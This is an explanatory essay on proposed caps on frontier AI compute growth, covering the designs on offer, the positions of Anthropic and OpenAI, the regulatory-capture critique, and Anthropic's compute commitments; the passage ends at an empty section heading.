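# Who in the AI industry would gain or lose from a cap on frontier compute growth, and who could enact one

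## What a cap on compute growth would limit, and what has been proposed

A cap on compute growth would limit how much the largest AI training runs could grow each year. Critics accuse the leading AI companies of wanting such limits because slower development would preserve their lead. Others think these companies have strong reason to block a cap, since they have contracted for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing capacity and need to use it.

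Part of the disagreement is about which limit people mean. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and GPT models, both called for limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Neither specified how much compute a training run could use. Many outsiders have proposed figures, but these differ by orders of magnitude.

### Training compute and two kinds of cap

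Training turns a network of random numbers into a working model. The developer feeds it text, images or problems, measures its errors and adjusts the numbers (the parameters) to reduce those errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For an ordinary language model, the total is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in use and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. With a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens, that is 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 145 days on 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

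Inference means running a model after training, whether to answer a customer's question in ChatGPT or to power the AI agents that a developer uses internally to write code and try out research ideas. Inference and training overlap in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), because the model must generate enormous amounts of output to be scored as part of its training. Whoever drafts a cap has to decide whether to count the computation used to generate that output.

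A growth cap fixes a yearly factor. If C is the size of the largest permitted run at the start and g is the factor, the limit after t years is C × g^t. An absolute cap fixes a number of operations and leaves it there. Small differences in g compound quickly:

| Yearly factor | Largest run after 3 years, as a multiple of the first | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (absolute cap at the starting level) | 1 | 1 |
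| 1.58 (0.2 orders of magnitude) | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 3.16 (0.5 orders of magnitude) | 32 | 316 |
| 5 | 125 | 3,125 |

A cap binds only if a developer would otherwise have exceeded it, so a cap that allows growth by a factor of 5 would have little effect on an industry whose compute grows by a factor of 4. The formula also doesn't specify whose run C refers to. The cap could be one yearly limit for every company (a common ceiling) or a separate limit for each company based on its own largest earlier run (a developer-specific cap). Very different companies would gain under the two designs, as a later section explains.

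To slow growth, a cap would have to undercut the rate that Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI reported in their 2024 analysis, *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*. Epoch is a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, and one of its largest estimates for a single model is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The true maximum is probably higher, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally do not disclose training compute for their closed models, and there seem to be no firm public estimates for the ones they released in 2026. Compute also does not rise with every release. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. If so, a growth cap based on OpenAI's own earlier runs would not have constrained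 GPT-5.

### Proposals that count compute

The best-known proposed numeric cap on compute growth comes from a 2023 essay, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, which argues for holding the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. That is 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Jaime Sevilla suggested the figure. The proposal was modelled on the 2°C climate target, a number that people with different policies and motives could all support, with the means of reaching it left for later.

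The base year matters more than the growth factor in this proposal. The essay sets the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP for 2022 and raises it by 0.2 orders of magnitude, or about 1.6x, each year, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 for 2026. It estimates that GPT-4 took 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so OpenAI could not have released it under the ceiling until March 2029. A training run as large as Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 would have to wait until 2036. The author back-dated the base, reasoning that a base set on the day of the agreement would reward anyone who stalled the talks. A commenter objected that companies without their own GPT-4 would be agreeing to second-class status for six years. The essay also assumed that compute was growing by 0.5 orders of magnitude, or about 3.2x, a year. Epoch later put the growth at 4 to 5x, which makes the proposed cut deeper than it looked at the time.

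*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* suggests measuring training runs by their "effective training footprint", which adjusts compute for algorithmic progress. If a new algorithm halves the compute that a model needs to reach a given score, every operation counts double. This would close the most obvious gap in any compute cap. Otherwise, a developer whose compute is capped at 2x growth per year, and whose methods also become twice as efficient each year, gets the equivalent of a run four times larger each year. But the adjustment requires somebody to measure algorithmic progress inside secretive companies, and it turns the cap into something close to a limit on capability. The target itself does not include this measure and is deliberately vague about measurement.

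The clearest example of an absolute cap is a draft international treaty that would ban armies as well as companies from developing, deploying, possessing or using AI systems above a "moratorium threshold". The threshold would start at 10^24 FLOP, and systems between 10^21 and 10^24 would remain legal under safety regulation. States would review these numbers at least once a year and could well lower the threshold, since better algorithms will, according to the draft, reduce the compute needed to build dangerous systems. An international agency could lift the ban only with strong evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Since 10^24 is less than a twentieth of the 2023 estimate for GPT-4, the treaty would outlaw products that the leading developers have been selling for years. Arguments about entrenchment therefore have little force against this cap, because it would eliminate the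 frontier business altogether.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, proposes regulating how a company divides its compute, whereas the earlier proposals regulate the size of a run. In the group's example, at least 70% of a company's compute goes to inference for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research whose code and results the company publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, including training, experiments and the company's own AI agents. Auditors with employee-like access would check the split. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, but the publication rule would discourage companies from using the safety share for work they want to keep from rivals. Companies would also have to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers'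 logs, because otherwise they could move their training work into the 70%.

Because this rule fixes a proportion of a company's compute, the permitted training budget grows with its stock of chips, and a company that doubles its capacity may double its largest run. The rule would be harsh in the first year and lenient afterward, roughly the opposite of a growth cap that starts from today's runs. A developer that had been spending half its compute on research and training would at first have to cut that by nine tenths.

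The AI Futures Project offered the shares as one of several options. It would also consider a temporary halt to all capability work, a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research, and a limit on the risk each company runs, as judged by outside assessors. The group liked counting compute because the numbers can be checked and a government would find it hard to use such a rule to target a company it disliked. It conceded that a constant share has a serious drawback, since most of the extra time comes early, when the systems are still fairly weak and the time is least useful.

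### What Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed

Anthropic has asked for regulation triggered by compute. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* mandatory outside testing for every model above a compute threshold, with government power to block the release of a model that poses unacceptable risks. A developer could exceed the threshold by any amount if its model passed.

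By September, Amodei wanted the whole field to go slower. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) took up the word "pacing", which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had used in an open letter that summer, and said it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei asked companies to give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic agreed to do unilaterally. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and governments to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Those limits could include a cap on compute growth, but they could also take many other forms, and his proposal for them gives no unit or number.

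The follow-up of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is more concrete. It sets out five principles for legislation and repeats that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Three cover risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Another is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen, before a developer may use a much more capable new model to help improve later models. The last would let the authorities stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level of capability without matching safety and security, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the waiting period, during which it may still use the new model for security and safety research.

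Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much the proposed waiting period would slow AI development. On generous assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic had also postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks while smaller research continued, and in the same model this delayed dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These are medians of very wide distributions from a single group's model, and Lifland thinks the last figure is a little too low. But if they are roughly right, the date of one large run matters far less than the research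 around it, and a cap on only the largest runs might slow progress less than its factor suggests.

OpenAI's proposal focuses on a different quantity. According to Reuters, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on 22 November for common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross these limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value is better. Its logarithm, the log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

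Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made this company policy, with the wider aim of limiting how far AI may surpass people. "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people," Altman wrote in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes in full. The limits would loosen as safeguards improve. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted that the proposal leaves out where the first limit would lie, who would check it, and what would happen to a company that crossed it.

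Perplexity tracks compute only in part. A bigger training run normally lowers it, but so do better methods. A member of the evaluation group METR, speaking for himself, preferred it to compute for that reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. But perplexity reflects pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and misses most of what OpenAI gained between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came from what it did to its models afterwards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the two models, almost three years apart, score about the same on OpenAI's published graph. If the industry had agreed in 2023 on a perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4's score, the limit would have allowed nearly all of that progress. The graph itself is open to doubt, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period and the test set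 is small, but perplexity is probably still inadequate as a measure on its own.

The leaders' proposals and a compute growth cap would constrain a developer at different points. Under Amodei's waiting period, a company could train a model with ten times the compute of its last one, as long as it didn't use the newest model for research for a few months. Under a 2x growth cap, it could use the newest model for research as soon as training ended, but its next training run could use at most twice the compute. A capability limit might stop a training run of any size.

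The leaders' versions could still be stricter than a cap on compute growth. A perplexity limit could hold every developer's pretraining where it is until monitoring improves, while a growth cap loosens every year whether or not anyone has learned to make the models safe. However, a capability limit would be lifted on evidence of safety, and the developers themselves will produce much of that evidence.

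### Whether any leading developer has backed a number

No leading developer appears to have endorsed a numeric limit on training compute, and none appears to have explicitly opposed one. The best evidence on Anthropic is indirect. Lifland says he disagrees with Amodei about how promising it is to cap the compute that companies spend on AI research, compared with blocking models at capability thresholds. That suggests Amodei finds such caps less promising than Lifland does. But a research cap covers experiments and internal AI agents as well as training, so Amodei could doubt its value without opposing a growth cap on the largest runs. Zvi likewise describes Anthropic as preferring capability tests, and complains that the company has not named a metric it would accept.

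OpenAI came closer to proposing a growth cap in February 2023, when Altman wrote in the essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it might at some point be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grows. He didn't specify a growth factor or a date. When OpenAI asked for common limits in November 2026, it asked for limits on perplexity.

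## The case that leaders want limits in order to shut out rivals

Many critics of Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals care more about who is making them than about the missing number. When a leading company wants the government to slow its market down, these critics suspect it of seeking protection from competitors. Economists have studied such requests for more than half a century, and the critics draw on three of their theories, which they occasionally name.

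### Why firms ask for regulation

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire their regulation and shape it for their own benefit. People now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase there. Stigler thought a politically powerful industry would prefer rules to cash because new firms would enter and claim a share of any subsidy, while control over entry keeps the gains with existing firms. He also expected regulators to slow the growth of new firms, and a cap on how fast a young company may scale up its training could have that effect.

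The theory predicts that an industry will get the regulation it wants when its firms are few and have a lot at stake, when the state can police entry, and when the people who pay are too scattered to oppose it. Frontier AI fits the first two conditions well, because a handful of companies train the largest models, in data centres that an inspector can find. It fits the third badly, because many of the customers are large businesses and some of the rivals are very rich. Stigler found that people in licensed occupations were less likely to work for businesses than people in unlicensed ones, and he reasoned that business employers had an incentive to oppose licensing.

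He also thought it impossible to regulate only part of an integrated market. If the business executives of one state agreed to raise their salaries, companies would hire from the next state. By the same logic, a cap on American developers alone would do little to protect them if their customers could switch to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. An incumbent seeking protection would want China to join the agreement or Chinese models to be barred from its market.

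Stigler's general claim was probably too strong. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five core weaknesses.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a dominant firm can profit from regulation even if every rival stays in business. In their model, the dominant firm sets the price, and many small rivals produce until the cost of one more unit equals that price. If the rivals' costs rise, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more or take some of their customers. It doesn't have to sell at a loss first, as it would to bankrupt them with low prices. A mandatory product standard might shut out rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

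The strategy pays if the price rises by more than the dominant firm's own average cost. Holding that firm's output steady, the price rise is:

Δp = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × ε_s))

Here ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), σ is the dominant firm's market share, and ε and ε_s measure how strongly customers' demand and the rivals' supply respond to price. Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, ε is 1 and ε_s is 2. A rule that adds $9 to the rivals' marginal cost then raises the price by $4, so the dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than $4 to its own average cost. If the firm had 90% of the market, the price would rise by only $1.50. A firm has most reason to raise its rivals' costs when they still supply a good part of the market and customers have no substitute for the product.

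A fixed cost, such as an annual audit, does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so in this model it affects the price only if it drives some rivals out or deters new ones. Salop and Scheffman mention that possibility only briefly, and Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. The critics of the AI companies talk mostly about fixed costs, so they need evidence that the burden is large enough to make companies leave the market or stay out of it.

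Bruce Yandle published *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition and consumer agency. He described how moral campaigners and businesses that profit can support the same regulation. The name comes from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support the laws because they sell more when the legal shops are shut. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued more specifically that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it, because neither moral appeals nor campaign money succeeds alone.

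The two groups want different details. Bootleggers don't want a law against drinking on Sundays, because they would lose customers. So Yandle looked for signs of the bootleggers' influence in the details of rules, such as grandfather clauses and stricter standards for new plants than for old ones. He thought a plain limit on output was sometimes enough to serve their interests.

In Yandle's terms, the Baptists in the AI debate include Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, whose bill would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei rejects a ban and asks for tests, outside evaluators and waiting periods. Yandle's theory would predict this split, since a ban would close the bootlegger's business too. But the same split would appear if Amodei sincerely believed a ban would do harm. It is also unusual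 for the supposed bootlegger to make the moral case himself, though Yandle described something similar in the climate debates of the 1990s, where "the bootleggers show up in Baptist costumes".

### How a slowdown could protect the leaders

The simplest version of the critique is that a freeze on training new models would let the company with the best model that day keep its lead. David Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He told NPR in September 2026, for *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, that after a freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". He estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and a freeze would preserve that gap.

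A growth cap lets every developer keep growing, but it may stop a challenger from catching up by outspending the leader, which is often its best method. Suppose the leader's largest training run is five times the size of the challenger's, and the cap lets each company double its own largest run every year. If both do, the leader's run will still be five times as large after five years, however much money investors would have given the challenger. A common ceiling on the size of runs would let the challenger catch up.

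Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, argued in Townhall that Meta has the most to lose. He wrote that its open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and that the gap will close unless Washington keeps it open. By his account, Meta also made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so it could afford to outspend the leaders if the law allowed it. Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's Claude wrote the column, with only a few edits from him, and concluded that the facts looked like a campaign for regulatory capture. Because Claude was asked to connect those facts, its conclusion is not independent evidence, and the column should be judged on its arguments.

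One of those arguments is about compliance costs. Audits cost roughly the same whatever a company earns, so a startup may be unable to afford audits that a large company can. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in October 2026, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If so, the cost is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue, which had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August. The same amount would be 40% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. A smaller developer would presumably need fewer evaluators, but it would have to need less than a hundredth as many to spend the same share of its revenue.

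This argument applies much better to Amodei's audits than to a cap on compute. A company far below the cap would have little to do except report its largest runs, which doesn't require a large legal staff. For companies it doesn't bind, a numerical cap would be among the cheaper AI rules to follow, a distinction critics often miss by treating "regulation" as one thing. A cap could harm competition by holding back a company that has the money to grow.

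The American Conservative adds a motive unrelated to startups, which is to save money. Frontier training is very expensive, and each leader spends partly because the others do. If they all slowed together, they could cut that spending without fear of being overtaken. The agreement would then be a cartel in the ordinary sense, a group of competitors who jointly restrain themselves to earn more. The article compares Amodei's wish to verify what each company does to the old railway cartels' demand for published rates, which let members catch anyone who secretly undercut the others.

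The comparison to a cartel is partly fair because a cartel needs verification, but so does any honest safety agreement, since a company that keeps its promise wants to know whether its rivals are keeping theirs. The premise that the leaders are "not exactly profitable" also fits them unevenly. OpenAI's losses were still growing in the second quarter of 2026, but by August Anthropic had reportedly made a positive adjusted operating income in its latest quarter. And a company can save money by slowing down only if it has not already committed to paying for the computers.

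Mandatory testing may also weigh more heavily on developers of open-weight models than on closed ones, because a company that gives its model away cannot easily withdraw it if a test later finds a problem. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, compared the leaders to pharmaceutical companies that design an approval process too costly for makers of generic drugs. The American Conservative suggests that open models are the real target, while conceding that Amodei's September essay did not mention them. It also argues that an agreement with China would restrain the cheap Chinese models, such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek, that compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. Stigler's theory would lead one to look for such a restraint on rivals, though almost anyone who fears a race with China would want the same agreement.

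### Who makes the charge

David Sacks has argued the longest that AI leaders want limits in order to shut out rivals. In October 2025, when he was the White House's "AI czar", he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging startups, The Decoder reported in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In August 2026 he warned that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers, and that companies would have to wait for approval of their models while China raced ahead.

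Sacks made his fullest statement on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, 2026). "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel," Sacks replied. He called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and said they were free to slow down whenever they liked (Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026).

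Sacks told the two companies to "go ahead" and slow down. He said this would be good business, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge product-liability claims and customers already prefer predictable models. But he objected to making restraint conditional on a particular regulatory framework, and to the policing of competitors "who aren't even at the frontier".

However, Sacks wrote in his post that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two companies "to agree not to build it". An agreement between the two largest competitors to hold back a product is the kind that antitrust law polices, which is why Amodei asked for a waiver. Within days of the post, four consumers had sued several developers over an alleged agreement to slow down. Sacks could consistently tell each company to slow down by itself, but he cannot consistently recommend an agreement and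 treat the request for legal cover as a pretence.

He also disagrees with other critics about whether rivals are catching up. He says the two leaders claim to be pulling away from everyone, and if they are, they have little need of a law to hold rivals back. Erickson thinks the rivals are four months behind and gaining, which would give the leaders a much better reason to want such a law. In Salop and Scheffman's model too, burdening rivals is more profitable when they are significant competitors.

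Several of the people making the charge would lose money if limits had the effects they describe. Bellamy's institute competes with the leaders. So does Cohere, a Toronto company whose co-founder Nick Frosst told NPR that "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" would "lock in the advantage of the small number of labs" with the most compute, capital and distribution. Perplexity, a San Francisco AI company, recommended scepticism towards any company that asks for regulation "that protects its market position". Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, said that rules aimed only at frontier developers would let incumbents write the rules and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists do well when startups can challenge large companies.

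Alvaro Bedoya, who served as an FTC commissioner under President Biden, has no obvious commercial interest and comes from the opposite political camp to Sacks. He told NPR that when powerful incumbents lock up a market, smaller rivals can no longer compete on quality and must choose "to be bought by the incumbent or to go out of business". The American Conservative's writers and HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) have political commitments but no evident stake in an AI company. The HotAir piece, which renewed the charge after Amodei's November essay, starts from Anthropic's self-interest. It argues that a company that has just listed its shares at about $1.5 trillion is asking only for one kind of regulation, not for AI to stop. NPR disclosed that Anthropic supports it financially.

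The rivals have a commercial stake, but they could still be right, because they know better than most people what would hurt them. If a limit held back only the leaders, Cohere and Bellamy's institute ought to welcome it, so their opposition suggests that they expect it to cover them too. Frosst told NPR he feared a "blanket" slowdown, and Bellamy an "industry-wide freeze". The closest proposal in NPR's report comes from Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, rather than from Amodei, who has proposed something else. Rice wants the United States and China to negotiate a halt to training and releasing new models.

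### Amodei's answer and how far the exemptions reach

Amodei answered the charge in August 2026, in a post on X addressed to the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He cited SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic supported and that he said exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He said that Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in an earlier bill, SB 1047, and that it wanted stricter government tests for frontier models than for weaker ones. His co-founder Jack Clark made a similar point in 2025, saying that simple rules with thresholds protecting startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem".

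Amodei's preferred version of a slowdown would limit the pace of "the very best models" but not of those catching up. He said that this would hurt the frontier companies' business and help challengers, including open-weight developers. Under such a rule, Bellamy's institute, which is six months behind, could catch up if the frontier stood still for six months. By Yandle's test of the small print, this looks like the reverse of a bootlegger's law, because it is stricter for the established producer than for the new one.

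The exemptions address the complaint that regulation would strangle startups, at least while they remain small. They do less for a company that is close to joining the leaders. Meta is far above the $500 million threshold and would get no relief. A startup would face the full cost of compliance when it crossed that threshold, and an open-weight developer would face the testing that Amodei supports just as its models approached the frontier. Under his version of pacing, challengers could catch up with the leaders but might not be able to pass them. The leaders could not pull away either, so the likely result is a group of companies at the frontier, none of them allowed to move ahead of the others.

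An exemption for small firms also reveals little about a company's motive for seeking limits. Stigler predicted that small firms would get favourable terms even in a scheme their industry had sought, because they have more influence over legislators than over the market. When the United States allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. A company that wanted protection from rivals might accept, or even offer, generous terms for firms too small to threaten it.

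Amodei has as much at stake as Cohere, and he described "Anthropic's preferred implementation" of pacing, which other companies and Congress may not adopt. His claim that it would hurt the frontier companies is also hard to test so far. On 30 November, the day he published his legislative principles and disclosed that Anthropic had postponed its next large training run, the company's shares rose 5%, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Investors evidently didn't panic, but the shares had just finished a volatile first week of trading, and one day's price is weak evidence that investors expected Anthropic to profit from slower progress.

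He also argued that AI concentrates power even without regulation, because better models take ever more compute, a point the critics tend to overlook. A challenger in an unregulated race may be free to overtake the leader, but to do so it has to pay for a training run several times larger each year, and most companies will never raise that money. A cap should therefore be compared with a race that has very few entrants, and some forms of cap would make it cheaper to stay in that race.

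### What motive can and cannot show

Some close observers of Anthropic think its leaders are sincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it" and called the capture charge a convenient line for some of Anthropic's competitors. But a policy can still be open to that charge when its backers are sincere. In Yandle's theory, a law that Baptists support on moral grounds still enriches bootleggers, and the theory allows one person to be both. People also find it easier to believe in a danger when the remedy benefits their employer.

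Equally, a selfish motive does not make a policy bad. The economist Sam Peltzman, who refined Stigler's theory, accepted that a rule can do good on balance and still burden small firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples. American drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. The banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, and many small banks left the business because of the cost. Someone who wants to repeal either law has to weigh the lost competition against the harm the law prevents, whatever the largest firms lobbied for.

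Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, made the same case with restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 of them despite its health inspectors, and although big chains probably find the rules easier to follow, few people would rather have no food safety law. This is a good answer to Sacks on testing, but it applies less well to a compute cap, because health inspectors don't limit how much a restaurant can expand each year. A limit on growth is much closer to the rules that worried Stigler.

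The critics' alternative is liability, which would be easier on small competitors. Erickson argued that audits cost a fixed amount while liability grows with what a product does, so a company with Anthropic's reach would bear more of it. Yandle made a related argument about pollution in 1999, saying that established firms preferred federal standards to common-law suits because judges were unpredictable and sometimes shut polluters down. If the leaders sought immunity from lawsuits in exchange for accepting a cap, that would be much better evidence of capture than anything in the proposals so far. Amodei's five principles of November do not include such immunity.

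Liability gives a developer good reason to prevent harms it can pay for, such as an ordinary data breach. It protects much less against a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns or leaves nobody able to sue, which are the cases people propose caps for. Someone who thinks such catastrophes are very unlikely can reasonably conclude that the lost competition outweighs a cap's benefits and prefer lawsuits. People who take the risk seriously may accept a good deal of entrenchment to avoid it, but would then want the form of cap that entrenches leaders least.

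## The case that leaders have committed too much money to accept a binding cap

There is a good argument that the leading developers would earn less in a slower industry, although people who suspect regulatory capture assume they would earn more. The developers agreed years in advance to pay for enormous amounts of computing capacity because they expected to train larger models and sell them to many more customers. If a law stops them from using that capacity as planned, they still owe the money. On this view, they should oppose any cap that binds, whatever their chief executives write.

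A bill that a company must pay with or without a cap can't by itself make the cap worse. What matters is how much the capacity earns in each case, and how much cost the company can shed if it earns less:

loss from a cap = revenue lost − costs avoided

Suppose a cap would cost a developer $3 billion in sales and reduce the compute it needs by $5 billion. If the developer rents by the month, it can stop renting the extra compute and come out $2 billion ahead. If it has a take-or-pay contract, which requires payment whether or not it uses the capacity, it saves nothing and loses $3 billion. Commitments therefore weaken the theory that the leaders want a cartel to save money on training. But a company whose sales would rise under a cap would gain from one despite its commitments, so the argument that leaders have committed too much money to accept a cap depends on how it would affect their sales.

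### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic is the best company to examine because it had to disclose its finances to sell shares. It filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it twice in November. Within six weeks, the press reported totals for its computing commitments ranging from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. Anthropic signed new contracts in that time, but most of the difference comes from what each total includes.

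| When | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| September, confidential draft | At least $518 billion | Expected spending with six partners over a decade |
| October, outsiders' sums | About $782–807 billion | Every contract with a stated amount in the public filing, including upper limits and estimates |
| 2 November, first amendment | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
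| 10 November, second amendment | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |

Reuters reported the September figure from a draft it had seen, in a story CNA published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. According to the draft, about 80% of the $518 billion could not be canceled or had to be paid regardless of use. That share comes from four commitments totaling $413.7 billion. Anthropic owed $161.2 billion on leases of equipment from the chip designer Broadcom, at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft. The rest was up to $84.5 billion for xAI, most of which Anthropic could cancel on 90 days' notice, and about $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. The 80% describes only the September draft, so it can't be applied to the later totals.

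In October, Tom's Hardware added up the contracts in the public prospectus and got $782–807 billion (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). The New York Times also reached $807 billion, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (2026). Of the extra $264–289 billion, $125–150 billion is an estimate for Google-designed chips due between 2028 and 2031. Contracts with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, add $86 billion, and larger deals with xAI (now SpaceXAI), Microsoft and Google account for the remaining $53 billion.

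The November total comes from Anthropic. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), it covers purchase commitments and leases signed up to and after 30 September, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It is higher than the October sums partly because it includes contracts that the prospectus mentions but doesn't describe, so outsiders couldn't count them.

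Anthropic's firmest commitment is the $276.2 billion it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses their machines. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) takes this figure from the first amendment to the filing. The Broadcom leases bring the sum to about $437 billion, roughly half of the latest total. The true binding share is probably well above half, since Anthropic also has few ways out of its contracts with Nscale and AMD.

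Under its take-or-pay contract with Amazon, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036 or pay the difference, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach. However, Sean points out that companies pay only as suppliers deliver capacity, so a company that has signed for a data centre due in 2029 isn't paying for it yet.

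Anthropic's early payments are modest relative to its cash. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months to 30 September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace of $17 billion a quarter. But it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and its share sales in November raised roughly another $100 billion. It could cover the first year's payments three times over from these funds, without any new revenue.

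The payments after the first year will be harder to cover. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Subtracting the first year leaves $381 billion over three and a quarter years, or about $117 billion a year. Compute cost 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026. To keep to that ratio, Anthropic would need about $213 billion of revenue a year, three times its recent pace. It forecasts $190–200 billion for 2028, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026), so the contracts are reasonable if the forecast is right. If revenue only doubled, to $136 billion, the average year's payments would leave $19 billion for salaries, marketing, commissions and everything else.

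### OpenAI and the cloud companies

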